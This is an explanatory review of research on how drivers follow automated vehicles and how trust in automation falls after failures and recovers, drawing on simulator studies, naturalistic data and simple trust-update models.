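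Chen and colleagues estimated that every 10 extra percentage points of time behind a truck reduced close following by 1.6 points. The 40-point increase would therefore account for about 6 points of the 10-point fall in close following. The rest of the fall was too small to distinguish from chance, so the data are consistent with their view that the mix of vehicles caused all of it, but do not prove it.

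The experiment does not show that people distrust automated trucks. It did not measure trust, and every truck was both automated and 15 m long, so people may have been responding to the truck's size. Participants also wore virtual-reality headsets, in which people tend to underestimate distances. In earlier studies on real roads, drivers followed vans and light trucks more closely than cars.

People also followed trucks about as closely as cars once they had closed up, with a median gap of 1.61 seconds behind trucks and 1.57 behind cars. The main difference was that they closed up on trucks less often. They spent 39 percent of their time behind trucks at gaps of under 3 seconds, compared with 56 percent behind cars. Some may have left a longer gap because they were preparing to overtake, which would suggest impatience rather than caution.

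### Why the results conflict

The experiments disagree partly because they asked different questions:

| Experiment | Drivers | Could they recognise the automated vehicle? | Gap behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahmati and colleagues | 9 | No | Shorter |
| Zhao and colleagues | 10 | On some runs | No difference if unrecognisable; otherwise shorter, longer or unchanged, depending on the driver |
| Soni and colleagues | 18 | Yes, on the "automated" runs | No reliable difference |
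| Reddy and colleagues | 47 | Yes, when it looked automated | Shorter at a standstill; no reliable difference in time gap |
| Chen and colleagues | 63 | Every truck was automated | Longer behind trucks |

An experiment can isolate the effect of how an automated car moves by preventing drivers from recognising it as automated, or the effect of their beliefs by letting them recognise it but making it move like any other car. On real roads, both effects occur together and may act in opposite directions. For example, a nervous driver may find an automated car pleasantly steady to follow but drop back when he notices the sensors.

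Averages can also hide opposite reactions. If half the drivers shorten their following gap by 0.3 seconds and half lengthen it by the same amount, the average stays the same. To find out whether trust explains the split, researchers would have to measure trust first and then check whether it predicts how each driver reacts. Reddy and colleagues did this and found little relationship between the two.

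Small samples make the problem worse because people's driving habits differ so much. With nine or ten participants, one or two habitual tailgaters can change the result. In the truck experiment, stable differences between drivers accounted for more than half of the variation in the main driving measures, while the experimental conditions accounted for no more than a tenth.

### Keeping back from a car you trust

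A driver may also leave a long gap behind a car that he trusts completely, because he needs time to react when it brakes. If both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and he takes one second to react, he covers 25 m before he starts to brake. If both cars brake equally hard, he needs a gap of at least 25 m, or one second, to avoid a collision.

Now suppose that the automated car brakes at 8 m/s² but he manages only 6 m/s². The distance a car needs to brake to a standstill is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration:

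- The automated car stops in 25² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 39 m.
- The following car stops in 25 + 25² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 77 m, including the distance it covers before the driver reacts.

The driver therefore needs a gap of about 38 m, or 1.5 seconds. If he is tired and takes half a second longer to react, he needs another 12.5 m.

The following driver can make this calculation even if he believes that the automated car notices every pedestrian and brakes only when it should. The better he thinks its brakes are, the more room he has reason to leave. Trust in the car's ability to stop can therefore lengthen headway, while trust that it will not stop needlessly can shorten it. A general question about whether he trusts the car would mix the two, which may be one reason trust scores predict headway so poorly.

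It is also hard to say whether a driver's headway after an abrupt stop is "excessive". He may have learned that the automated vehicle ahead brakes harder than he assumed, and if so, a headway of 1.5 seconds suits the vehicle better than his earlier 1 second. Judging whether the new gap is excessive requires knowing how hard the vehicle brakes, how often it brakes that hard and how quickly he reacts.

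Prudence and distrust would lead him to behave differently in front of the car. If the stop has made him think the car is generally unreliable, he should leave more room both when he follows it and when he pulls out ahead of it. If he has only learned that it can brake hard, he should leave more room behind it but might accept less in front, since a car with strong brakes is better able to avoid hitting him. Soni and colleagues' procedure would suit such a test because participants both followed and pulled out ahead on every run.

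None of the experiments described here compared drivers' headway after an abrupt stop with their headway after a gentle one. In Reddy and colleagues' simulator, the car ahead braked harshly to a standstill, but they estimated only one standstill gap and one time gap for each drive, so their results cannot show whether a participant dropped back afterwards. The second half of Rahmani and colleagues' claim is therefore plausible but lacks direct support. *Trust-Aware Control of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Interactions with Human Drivers* (2022) builds on a similar idea, proposing that an automated car should take the following driver's trust into account when it plans its speed.

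### Crashes from behind

Some drivers leave too little room or pay too little attention to stop in time when an automated vehicle brakes. Reddy and colleagues cited a 2019 analysis by Xu and colleagues of real crashes between automated and human-driven vehicles. In the most common type, a human driver ran into the back of a stationary automated vehicle. The explanation given was that the automated vehicle had braked suddenly, for instance for a pedestrian, and the driver behind had not noticed in time.

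Overtrust could cause such crashes, because a driver who expects an automated car to be smooth and cautious may follow it closely and watch it less. In Reddy and colleagues' simulator, participants with more trust also seemed to brake harder behind a car that looked automated, though this result was not quite significant. They may have braked harder because they had left themselves less room.

But a driver who was looking at his phone, or who mistook the car for an ordinary one and expected it to brake like one, would hit it too. The crash pattern also cannot show that people follow automated cars more closely than other cars unless we know how often human drivers are hit from behind per mile on the same streets.

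Longer headways might not prevent all of these crashes. Chen and colleagues recorded 113 times when a participant came within 1.5 seconds of hitting the vehicle ahead. These were no rarer when there were more trucks, even though participants then kept longer gaps on average. Most happened near the ramps, when a participant was closing in quickly on a slower vehicle. A driver who usually keeps a long gap can still hit a car that stops unexpectedly.

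## Does riding in an automated vehicle change how closely people drive afterwards?

A user also has to choose a headway when she takes back control of an automated car. Suppose her car has followed a van for twenty minutes at 72 km/h, staying 10 m (half a second) behind it. She used to keep a two-second gap when driving herself, but after taking over she keeps a gap of 1.5 seconds. Researchers call a change like this a carryover effect.

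Trust is one possible cause. The automation kept the short gap without trouble, so she may now believe that such gaps are safe. Her perception may also have adapted, so that a 30 m gap seems generous after twenty minutes of looking at a van 10 m away. Habit could lead her either to stay close, because she has got used to it, or to go back to the way she has always driven.

### After twenty minutes in a convoy

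Automated vehicles could save fuel and road space by driving in close convoys, or platoons. In a German simulator experiment published in 2014, 19 people followed a car manually for 12 km, rode behind it in automated mode for 33 km, then drove manually for another 12 km. The automation drove at 100 km/h and stayed 0.3 seconds, or about 8 m, behind the car. When the automation switched off, the car ahead pulled away, so participants had to choose a new gap.

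The drivers' average headway was 2.7 seconds before the automated ride and 2.1 seconds after it, a difference of about 17 m. A few people drove only half a second behind the car ahead.

To check whether a long drive alone makes people follow more closely, the researchers had another 22 people drive the whole route manually. Their headway grew along the way. In the automated group, headway returned to its earlier level about 10 km after the ride, which also makes tiredness an unlikely explanation. However, the researchers added the manual group later, in a different city, and did not assign people to the groups at random.

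The researchers favoured sensory or cognitive adaptation as the explanation. In the sensory version, a gap looks larger to someone who has just spent twenty minutes at 8 m. In the cognitive version, people have learned that nothing bad happened at a short distance, so they accept more risk. That belief is close to trust because it is based on the automation's record. The experiment's results are consistent with both versions.

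More than half the participants described the automated ride as highly uncomfortable, and none called it comfortable. Yet about two-thirds rated the system as safe or more safe than unsafe. The researchers did not report whether the people who rated the system safest also followed the vehicle ahead most closely afterwards.

Brandenburg and Skottke (2014) analysed the same experiment in finer detail in *Switching from manual to automated driving and reverse*. They also found that people followed more closely after the ride, but this is not an independent replication.

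### Comparing two automated headways

The convoy experiment used only one automated headway. *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?* (Louw, Goncalves and colleagues, 2021) compared two. The researchers recruited 32 people for a simulator study at the University of Leeds and analysed data from 28. Everyone first drove manually on an urban road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit, then alternated between automated and manual drives of about five minutes each. The automation kept a headway of 0.5 seconds in one half of the experiment and 1.5 seconds in the other.

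In Louw and colleagues' study, participants' average headway fell from 3.78 seconds on the first manual drive to 2.7 seconds on the manual drives that followed automation. Some of this drop probably came from practice, which the study could not separate from the effect of automation because the first drive always came before any automation and no group drove manually throughout. Practice also seemed to shorten headways in Reddy and colleagues' simulator. Louw and colleagues acknowledged that 3.78 seconds is longer than people usually keep on real roads.

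Headway fell by 1.25 seconds after the short automated headway and by 0.9 seconds after the long one. Practice cannot easily explain this difference of 0.35 seconds (about 6 m at 40 mph), because half the participants experienced the short headway first and half the long one. The difference is therefore better evidence of carryover than the overall drop, although it is much smaller.

The handover also affected headway. In half the drives, the car ahead stayed in place while the participant took over. In the other half, it turned off beforehand and a new car appeared later. Headway fell by 1.23 seconds when the car stayed and by 0.92 seconds when it left. A driver who takes over half a second behind another car has to drop back deliberately, and may stop once the gap feels acceptable. The researchers measured headway only after it had settled, but the starting gap could still have influenced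 where it settled.

#### Do people have to see the gap?

Some participants used the automation at Level 2 and could watch the road, while others used it at Level 3 and played an arrow-search game on a touchscreen. Headway fell by about the same amount in both groups, although we would expect a smaller drop among the people playing the game if carryover came from staring at a short gap.

This counts somewhat against a purely visual explanation. But the Level 3 group may have glanced up during the game, and everyone could see the car ahead during the handover, which generally took 10 to 13 seconds. The experiment could also have missed a moderate difference, because the groups had only 15 and 13 people.

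#### Did drivers notice the change?

Louw and colleagues concluded that drivers were unaware of having changed their behaviour. Participants disagreed about whether the automation had affected their driving, and their answers did not match their measured headways.

After the short setting, 92 percent of participants said they had not kept the same distance as the automation. They were right: their average headway was about 2.5 seconds, five times the automation's. But they seem not to have realised that their headway had moved closer to the automation's.

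Of these participants, 84 percent also disagreed that the short setting kept a safe distance, whereas 76 percent thought the long setting was safe. Yet they followed more closely after the short setting.

### Copying the traffic alongside

People may follow more closely when they drive beside automated vehicles, even if they haven't ridden in one. Gouy, Wiedemann and colleagues (2014), in *Driving next to automated vehicle platoons*, had 30 people follow a car on a simulated motorway. The vehicles in nearby platoons kept headways of either 0.3 or 1.4 seconds, and a third condition had no platoons. Participants followed the car ahead more closely beside the 0.3-second platoons than beside the 1.4-second ones, and spent more time at headways of less than one second.

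Trust in the platoons does not easily explain this, because participants' safety depended mainly on the car they were following. Seeing the short gaps in the platoons alongside may instead have made participants' own gap look large, or suggested that driving close was normal on that road.

The effect did not carry over from one platoon condition to the next, which Gouy and colleagues took as a sign that it doesn't last. This need not conflict with the convoy experiment, where headway recovered within 10 km, or about six minutes at 100 km/h. Seeing short gaps from the next lane is also a weaker experience than sitting 8 m behind another car.

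Imitation does not appear in every situation. In *Overtaking automated truck platoons*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) expected drivers to imitate the short gaps between closely spaced trucks, and so to pass them faster when the road ahead was clear. In their simulator, 35 people overtook platoons of three or five trucks with 5 or 25 m between them. The spacing had no overall effect on average speed. With five trucks, people drove faster past the widely spaced platoon, perhaps because it was 165 m long instead of 85 m and they wanted to get past it. Speed is only an indirect measure of imitation, so this result does not contradict the finding about headway.

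### The moment of taking over

Headway can also change during a takeover for reasons unrelated to the earlier ride. Varotto, Hoogendoorn and colleagues, in *Empirical Longitudinal Driving Behaviour in case of Authority Transitions*, analysed data from 67 people in a simulator at Delft. One group used adaptive cruise control set to a headway of 1.5 seconds until its sensor failed. Their average headway rose from 1.30 seconds on the stretch of motorway before the failure to 2.10 seconds on the stretch that included it.

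The larger gap does not necessarily show that drivers lost trust in the system and kept further back, because the car slowed down by itself when the sensor failed. Half the drivers took more than 3.85 seconds to press the accelerator. By then, the typical car had lost about 18 km/h, so the gap would have grown even if the driver's trust had not changed.

The average of 2.10 seconds also includes driving after the sensor had recovered, when people could switch the system back on. They had to drive manually for only about 500 m. Varotto and colleagues reported no trust ratings, so their results cannot separate caution from the car's own braking.

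On real roads, the gap to the car ahead often shrinks when drivers switch off adaptive cruise control. Varotto, Farah and colleagues had 23 people use the system on a motorway near Munich during rush hour for *Adaptations in driver behaviour characteristics during control transitions* (2020). In dense traffic, the average gap fell from about 23 to 18 m within two seconds of drivers switching it off. They also cited earlier road tests in which average headway fell from 1.79 to 1.40 seconds.

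But these drivers chose when to take over, and often did so because they were approaching a slower car. The shrinking gap may therefore have been their reason for taking over rather than a result of using the automation.

A much larger set of recordings has the same difficulty. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads and examined 2,031 in which the car was closing on the one ahead as the automation switched off. They measured danger by time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5 percent of cases, the shortest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before.

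When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch, which suggests their braking needed time to take effect. Each recording ends ten seconds after the switch, so it cannot show whether a driver keeps a shorter headway for the next few kilometres.

Simulators may also exaggerate what happens after automation. In *Automation aftereffects*, Pipkorn reports smaller effects on a test track than earlier simulator studies had found. Drivers took over well before road works and none crashed, though their speed and acceleration rose slightly. They had to avoid the road works, not follow another car, so the experiment doesn't show whether the carryover in headway would also be smaller on a real road.

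### Trust or adaptation?

The trust explanation faces a difficulty from the start. Trust in Lee and See's sense requires dependence, but once the user takes over, the automation is no longer driving. Trust could still affect her headway in two ways:

- **Trust as confidence.** A good ride makes her feel safer on the road in general, so she leaves less room.
- **Trust as advice.** She thinks the automation knows what a safe gap is, so she moves towards the gap it kept.

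The Leeds results don't fit well with the idea that drivers treat the car's headway as advice, because people moved further towards the headway that most of them considered unsafe. Confidence in the car could still explain the change, since someone can dislike its following distance and still trust its steering and braking.

The recovery in the convoy experiment also fits perceptual adaptation better than a change in trust. Participants learned nothing new about the automation during those last 10 km, so they had no obvious reason to trust it less. If their perception had adapted to short gaps, we would expect it to readjust as they drove with longer gaps.

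People also seem to judge an automated car's headway differently from their own. In *From Manual to Automated Driving*, Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues (2025) found that drivers generally wanted adaptive cruise control to keep a longer headway than they kept themselves. Using the system increased their trust in automated vehicles, but they felt less safe when its headway didn't match their preference. Trust can therefore rise with experience even if the user dislikes the gap, which makes the confidence explanation harder to dismiss.

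Long-standing habits limit how far any of these influences can go. *Once a driver, always a driver*, a simulator study of 38 people, found that the headway they kept in manual driving helped to predict how they behaved when they took over from automation, usually on a later date. This is compatible with carryover, since a habitual tailgater and a cautious driver could both follow half a second closer after a ride and still differ as much as before.

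Habits can also change with long use. For *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026) interviewed 60 Australian drivers, some of whom found parking harder in a car without the sensors or camera they were used to. The researchers argued that trust, habit and beliefs about what a system can do jointly shape such changes. They also cited an experiment in which people who had used lane-keeping assistance kept taking long glances away from the road after returning to manual driving. Interviews cannot show which cause matters most, and these covered everyday assistance systems rather than how closely people follow other vehicles after a fully automated ride.

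### Separating the explanations

In both the convoy and Leeds experiments, the automation kept a shorter headway than participants had, on average, kept themselves. Even the "long" setting in Leeds was 1.5 seconds, far below the 3.78 seconds of the first drive. If the rides were reasonably smooth, the explanations based on confidence, advice and adaptation would all predict closer following afterwards.

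A better test would vary smoothness and headway separately, with one headway clearly longer than the user's own and the other clearly shorter. The explanations then make different predictions about her headway after the ride:

| Automated ride | Perceptual adaptation | Trust as confidence | Trust as advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, long headway | Longer | Shorter | Longer |
| Abrupt, short headway | Shorter | Longer | Little change |

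The abrupt ride with a short headway is more informative because all three predictions differ. After the smooth ride with a long headway, advice and adaptation would look the same. None of the experiments described here used this design, and no other published experiment seems to have used it.

A car following half a second behind another has to brake sharply whenever the other car does, so a short headway tends to make the ride abrupt. Researchers could avoid this by having the automation drive smoothly or abruptly on an empty road first, then follow a car at a steady speed. They could measure the user's trust just before she takes over and ask her to estimate the distance between two other cars just afterwards. If she overestimates it after a ride with a short headway, her perception has probably changed. If her estimate is accurate but she follows more closely, she is more likely to have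 changed her mind about what is safe.

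## Why would trust fall quickly and recover slowly?

Rahmani and colleagues also claim in their survey that people regain trust in an automated vehicle slowly and unevenly after it fails. A common explanation, that trust is easy to lose and hard to win, combines two claims. The first is that trust takes many good drives to return to its earlier level after a failure. The second is that a bad experience lowers trust by more than an equally surprising good experience raises it, which researchers call asymmetry, or negativity bias. Trust can recover slowly even in someone who gives good and bad experiences the same weight.

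### One equation for gains and losses

Suppose a user rates her trust in her car from 0 to 1 after every drive, and we score the car's performance on the same scale. A simple model of how her trust changes is

*T*(*t* + 1) = *T*(*t*) + *a*[*P*(*t*) − *T*(*t*)]

Here *T*(*t*) is her trust before drive number *t*, *P*(*t*) is the car's performance on that drive, and *T*(*t* + 1) is her trust afterwards. The difference in brackets is the surprise, meaning how much better or worse the car drove than she expected given her trust. The constant *a* lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far her trust moves in response. If *a* is 1, her new trust depends only on the latest drive. If *a* is 0.1, her trust moves a tenth of the way towards the latest performance. Any value below 1 makes trust lag behind performance, which is the inertia of trust.

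Suppose her trust and the car's normal performance are both 0.9. Then the car brakes hard on an empty motorway, which we count as a performance of 0. If *a* is 0.4, her trust falls to 0.9 + 0.4 × (0 − 0.9) = 0.54. The next normal drive raises it by 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.54), or about 0.14, and the one after that by about 0.09. It therefore takes two normal drives for her trust to pass 0.72, the point at which she has regained half of what she lost.

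Now suppose she gains trust more slowly than she loses it, with *a* at 0.4 for bad surprises and 0.1 for good ones. The failure does the same damage, but regaining half the loss takes seven good drives:

| | Trust if *a* is always 0.4 | Trust if *a* is 0.4 for losses and 0.1 for gains |
|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| After the failure | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| After 1 good drive | 0.68 | 0.58 |
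| After 2 good drives | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| After 5 good drives | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| After 7 good drives | 0.89 | 0.73 |

Trust falls faster than it recovers in both columns. Even with equal rates, one bad drive lowers trust by 0.36 and the next good drive restores less than half of that, because the failure was a surprise of 0.9 and the good drive a surprise of only 0.36. Slow recovery alone therefore does not prove that the rates differ.

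#### Lee and Moray's version

The equation simplifies one that Lee and Moray developed from their 1992 pasteurisation experiment. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) summarise the experiment in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Participants ran the plant 60 times over three days, and a pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose gradually while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault. Lee and Moray predicted trust on each trial from trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. A fault could therefore lower trust even if the operator had prevented a loss of output.

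Lee and See described the general pattern as exponential, with a fault having its largest effect immediately and the rest fading over time. A related time-series equation, which also included self-confidence, accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variation in operators' reliance. This supports the idea that reliance has inertia but does not show that a one-line equation can predict trust equally well.

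#### Faults that pass and faults that stay

Inertia can leave a user with too much trust or too little. Lee and See distinguished acute failures from chronic ones. After an acute failure, such as a faulty sensor that a garage replaces, the automation returns to its earlier capability. A chronic failure, such as a software bug that nobody fixes, permanently reduces that capability.

After an acute failure, the user distrusts a car that is already working properly again, but after a chronic failure, the lag makes her trust the car more than it deserves. If the car's performance drops permanently from 0.9 to 0.5 and *a* is 0.4, her trust falls from 0.90 to 0.74, 0.64 and 0.59 over the next three drives, which is still above 0.5.

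Lee and See reported that chronic failures reduce trust only until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. The equation does not include this effect. If a car always brakes for the shadow of a particular bridge, its user can learn to press the accelerator there, and her trust may then rise even though the software has not improved.

### What would prove that losses weigh more?

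Researchers can test for asymmetry by comparing good and bad surprises of the same size. If a user's trust is 0.5, a drive scored 0.9 and a drive scored 0.1 are equally surprising. With *a* at 0.4 in both directions, trust would rise by 0.16 after the good drive or fall by 0.16 after the bad one. A fall larger than the rise would be evidence of asymmetry. Alternatively, researchers can record trust after many events and estimate *a* separately for gains and losses.

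Both methods depend on how researchers score a failure. Scoring the needless stop as 0 was arbitrary. If the user experienced it as −0.9, setting *a* to 0.2 would produce the same fall to 0.54. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a single drop in trust whether a person gives failures extra weight or found this failure especially bad.

#### Forty recommendations in a row

Yang and colleagues tested for negativity bias with 75 people. Participants looked at 150 pictures, spent four minutes on another memory task, and then tried to pick the picture they had seen before from each of 40 pairs. For each pair, they chose a picture, saw an automated aid's recommendation, chose again and learned whether their final answer was right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group.

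A wrong recommendation lowered trust in the aid by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average, and a correct one raised it by 1.2 to 1.9. The gap remained when Yang and colleagues compared trials in which the participants' own answers were the same. When participants were wrong both before and after seeing the recommendation, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 4.2 points and a correct one raised it by 1.6. When they were right both times, the figures were 3.7 and 1.2.

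Yang and colleagues concluded that failures affect trust more than successes do. The raw changes in trust were larger after failures, but failures were also more surprising. In the group with the 80 percent aid, average trust was about 74 at the end. If a wrong recommendation counts as 0 and a correct one as 100, a failure by then differed from average trust by 74 points and a success by 26. Someone who adjusted their trust by the same fraction of that gap each time would lose 2.8 times as much after a failure as they gained after a success. The observed ratios in the two comparisons were 2.6 and 3.1.

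Failures can also seem to affect trust more than successes do simply because they are rarer. Suppose an aid is right four times for every time it is wrong. For a person's trust in it to stay steady, each failure must lower that trust by as much as four successes raise it. Many earlier studies had a larger imbalance. Yang and colleagues describe one in which participants had about 20 good experiences with the automation and one or two bad ones.

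One result counts against the equal-rates model. The model predicts that people with lower trust lose less after a failure and gain more after a success. People with the 70 percent aid ended with average trust of about 57, and people with the 90 percent aid with about 82, but Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in these losses or gains. Trust may have differed less earlier in the session, which would have made any such effect harder to detect.

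The experiment also showed that people judge automation partly by the outcome. Trust fell by 5.0 points after a wrong recommendation if it led participants to abandon a correct answer, but by 3.7 if they kept their answer. By analogy, a needless stop might reduce trust more if the car behind nearly hits the user's car than if the road is empty, even though the software made the same mistake.

#### Separate rates for good and bad spells

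Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, came closer to the test needed to show asymmetry. They had 51 people supervise a simulated formation of robots searching for 30 survivors. Participants could spread the robots out to search faster or bring them together to detect survivors more reliably, and they reported changes in their trust, up or down, in steps of 5 points. The researchers fitted one set of parameters to periods when the robots were finding survivors faster than a benchmark based on the search so far, and another to periods when they were slower.

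Williams and colleagues classed about 59 percent of participants as ambivalent, meaning that their trust was about equally persistent in good and bad spells. Another 33 percent were quick to lose trust and slow to gain it, and 8 percent were slow to lose it and quick to gain it. The predictions hardly changed when trust depended on its last two values instead of only the last one, which supports using the simpler equation.

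These percentages cannot be used to estimate how many people have a negativity bias, because Williams and colleagues sorted people by how persistent their trust was, not by how strongly it responded to performance. In the ambivalent group, the estimated response to performance was nearly three times as strong in bad spells as in good ones. In the group that was supposedly quick to lose trust, estimated trust was lower when performance was better, so something other than the robots' success may have been affecting these people's ratings. The study is good evidence that people differ, but weaker evidence that the labels describe the groups accurately.

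#### Ten intersections

Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, found a pattern that is hard to explain if trust rises and falls at equal rates. They showed people online recordings of a simulated Level 2 car approaching ten intersections. On a good approach, the car started slowing more than 60 m before the stop line. On a bad one, it started less than 25 m away and braked hard. Participants rated their trust after each intersection, and the researchers analysed the ratings of 138 people.

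In one version of the drive, average trust started at about 77, rose over five smooth stops and fell sharply at the first hard stop. It partly recovered over the next three smooth stops, then fell again at a second hard stop, but by less. The equal-rates model can account for the smaller second drop, because trust was lower before the second hard stop and had less far to fall.

The model does not explain the slow recovery. The hard stop widened the gap between trust and normal performance, so according to the model, each smooth stop afterwards should have raised trust more than the smooth stops at the start did. Liu and colleagues found that trust rose more slowly, and suggested that participants had realised the automation was imperfect. The finding is based on average curves, and individual ratings varied widely around them.

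Liu and colleagues also classed 102 participants as "confident" and 36 as "skeptical." The skeptics started with less trust and lost it faster. As with Zhao and colleagues' believers and skeptics, the researchers used these characteristics to form the groups, so the groups were bound to differ in them. But fitting a separate model to each group reduced the error in predicting trust by about 30 percent. This fits the survey's claim that recovery is uneven, at least in the sense that it varies from person to person.

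### When experience makes trust harder to move

A user may respond less to good driving after a failure than before it simply because she has more experience by then. She learns a lot from seeing the car stop for the third time, but very little from seeing it stop for the 201st.

The simplest model sets trust equal to the share of drives that went well. After nine good drives and one bad one, trust is 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9. Another failure lowers it to 9 ÷ 11, or about 0.82. The user then needs four good drives to regain half the loss and nine to regain all of it, even though every drive has the same weight. Her caution is reasonable, and slow recovery can be a sign of good calibration, because a car that has failed twice in 11 drives does not yet have a record of nine successes in ten.

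Yang and colleagues describe a more elaborate model of this type, which represents trust as a probability distribution. It reflects three regularities: trust after an event depends on trust before it, failures affect trust more than successes do, and trust stabilizes with repeated use.

Ka and Ukkusuri (2026), in *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation*, varied how heavily failures counted in a simulation. Their simulated drivers received false travel times from a navigation service for 50 days and then accurate ones again. The drivers kept a running count of good and bad guidance, in which old evidence lost 5 percent of its weight each day.

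In Ka and Ukkusuri's model, trust took 38 days to return to 95 percent of its earlier level when good and bad guidance counted equally, and 88 days when bad guidance counted 15 times as much. Asymmetry therefore explains only part of the slow recovery. Ka and Ukkusuri chose the parameters for illustration and did not estimate them from real drivers, so the number of days is not a forecast.

With the most severe misinformation, traffic returned to normal as soon as the guidance was accurate again, but trust took about 77 days to recover. Ka and Ukkusuri called this delay hysteresis. Lee and See used the term more narrowly, for a delay that depends on the direction of the change. Trust would show hysteresis in their sense if it fell within a day of a decline in the car's performance but took a month to rise after an improvement. Lee and See suggested looking for this pattern in trust but did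 not report finding it.

### Do losses win in the long run?

Asymmetry would matter most for a car that fails every so often, because it could keep trust permanently too low. Suppose a car performs at 0.9 on nine drives and at 0 on every tenth, so its average is 0.81. If *a* is 0.4 for both losses and gains, the user's trust swings between about 0.54 and 0.90 but also averages 0.81 in the long run. If *a* is 0.4 for losses and 0.1 for gains, her trust never gets above 0.72 and averages about 0.59, because each failure happens before she has recovered from the previous one.

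This is one way to understand Lee and See's statement that an automated system's worst behaviour tends to shape trust in it. They based this statement on Muir and Moray's experiments, and noted that negative interactions between people also have more influence than positive ones.

*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) gave each robot failure 1.5 times the effect of a success, yet the simulated people gained more trust in total than they lost. Total losses were 0.31 times total gains overall, 0.13 times when the robots were 90 percent reliable, and 0.53 times when they were 30 percent reliable. These results seem at first to contradict the claim that trust falls quickly and recovers slowly.

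Kalluri gave two explanations: failures were too rare to outweigh successes, and the robots could repair trust through communication and transparency. Rarity explains the results for the reliable robots well, because nine successes worth 1 point each add 9 points and one failure subtracts 1.5, a loss-to-gain ratio of 0.17. It does not explain the results for the unreliable robots, because three successes would add 3 points and seven failures would subtract 10.5, a ratio of 3.5. The repair mechanisms probably produced most of their gains. In another scenario, where robots were only 40 percent reliable, average trust ended at 73 out of 100, the highest of the five scenarios Kalluri compared, so trust in this simulation clearly depended on much more than performance.

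Comparing a person's total gains and losses in trust is a poor test of asymmetry, because the difference between them is the net change in her trust, which depends on where she started. To find out whether failures affect trust more than successes do, researchers have to look at individual events.

### When distrust cuts off the evidence

Every calculation so far assumes that the user keeps using the automation. If a failure makes her switch it off, she no longer sees how well it drives, so she has no reason to trust it more. Lee and See described this as a loop in which people don't use a system they distrust, and so cannot learn that it deserves more trust.

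The loop can turn a small difference between people into a large one. Suppose users switch the automation off whenever their trust is below 0.55. One user starts at 0.90 and another at 0.95, and both experience the same failure, with *a* at 0.4. The first user's trust falls to 0.54, so she drives manually from then on and her trust stays there. The second user's trust falls to 0.57, so he leaves the automation on, and after two good drives his trust is 0.78. Lee and See thought this kind of feedback might explain why people's trust in automation varies so much, and why people often end up using it either all the time or never.

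The loop is stronger when people cannot observe the automation without relying on it. A driver who ignores a collision warning system can still notice whether it sounds at the right moments, but a driver who brakes for herself cannot see when the automation would have braked. Lee and See suggested that this may be why trust did not fully recover in Lee and Moray's experiment when the automation became more reliable. A driver can break the loop by trying the automation again on a quiet road, and she may also hear from a friend that it has improved.

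#### First impressions

The loop may also explain why first impressions last. Lee and See cited a 1998 experiment in which people trusted and relied on automation less if it had been unreliable at first, even after it improved. Trust held up better when reliability started high and declined than when it started low and rose.

The one-line equation cannot explain a lasting effect of this kind. With *a* at 0.4, the influence of the user's starting trust shrinks by 40 percent with every drive, so less than 1 percent remains after ten. But if a poor start leads her to stop using the automation, she never has the later drives that would reduce this influence.

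A good start does not always protect trust. Lee and See also described people who expected automation to be perfect and stopped using it when they found it was not. Perhaps early trust is more resilient when it comes from experience than from advertising, but neither finding is a test of this.

#### Small faults that nobody can predict

In the experiments that Lee and See reviewed, a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large but constant error. Suppose one car always stops 3 m short of the line, while another stops anywhere between 1 m short of it and 1 m past it. The first car's errors are larger, but its user can predict them after a few stops. Other research that Lee and See cited found that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance.

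If *P* measures only the size of the error, the equation predicts more trust in the second car. To predict correctly, the equation would have to compare each stop with what the user expects in that situation rather than with her overall trust.

A constant *a* also cannot produce a sudden collapse in trust. Lee and See reported some evidence that trust drops steeply once reliability falls below a certain level. Estimates of that level ranged from 60 to 90 percent, depending on the system, so designers could not apply it to cars as a general threshold.

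### When a failure says something about the software or its makers

How long a failure affects trust may also depend on what the user thinks it revealed. This is an inference from Lee and See's framework, and none of the experiments described here tested it.

If the user sees a needless stop only as bad performance, every normal drive is evidence that the car performs well. If she concludes that the software mistakes shadows for obstacles, she has a belief about process, and only normal drives past a strong shadow are evidence against it. Suppose she needs seven such drives to regain half her trust, as in the slower example above, and meets a strong shadow on one drive in ten. Regaining half her trust would then take about 70 drives.

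A belief about purpose could last even longer. Suppose she decides that the manufacturer cares more about selling cars than about safety. Smooth drives would do little to change her mind, because a company with that motive would also want its cars to drive smoothly. She might need different evidence, such as the company recalling the car at its own expense.

An explanation could also shorten the recovery. If she learns that an update has fixed the problem with shadows, her trust might return before her next drive. So beliefs about process could make distrust last longer but also end more suddenly.

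An experiment could show three groups the same hard stop followed by the same smooth drives. One group would get no explanation, one would hear that the software misreads shadows, and one would hear that the manufacturer had ignored complaints about the brakes to save money. If the inference is right, trust should recover at different speeds in the three groups, even though the car performed identically for all of them.

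### The driver behind keeps watching

The driver behind an automated car, unlike its user, cannot switch the automation off, so he can still observe how it drives after he stops trusting it. If the car brakes for no reason and he increases his following gap from one second to three, he can still see whether it drives smoothly for the next ten minutes. By this reasoning, his trust should be less likely than the user's to stay low.

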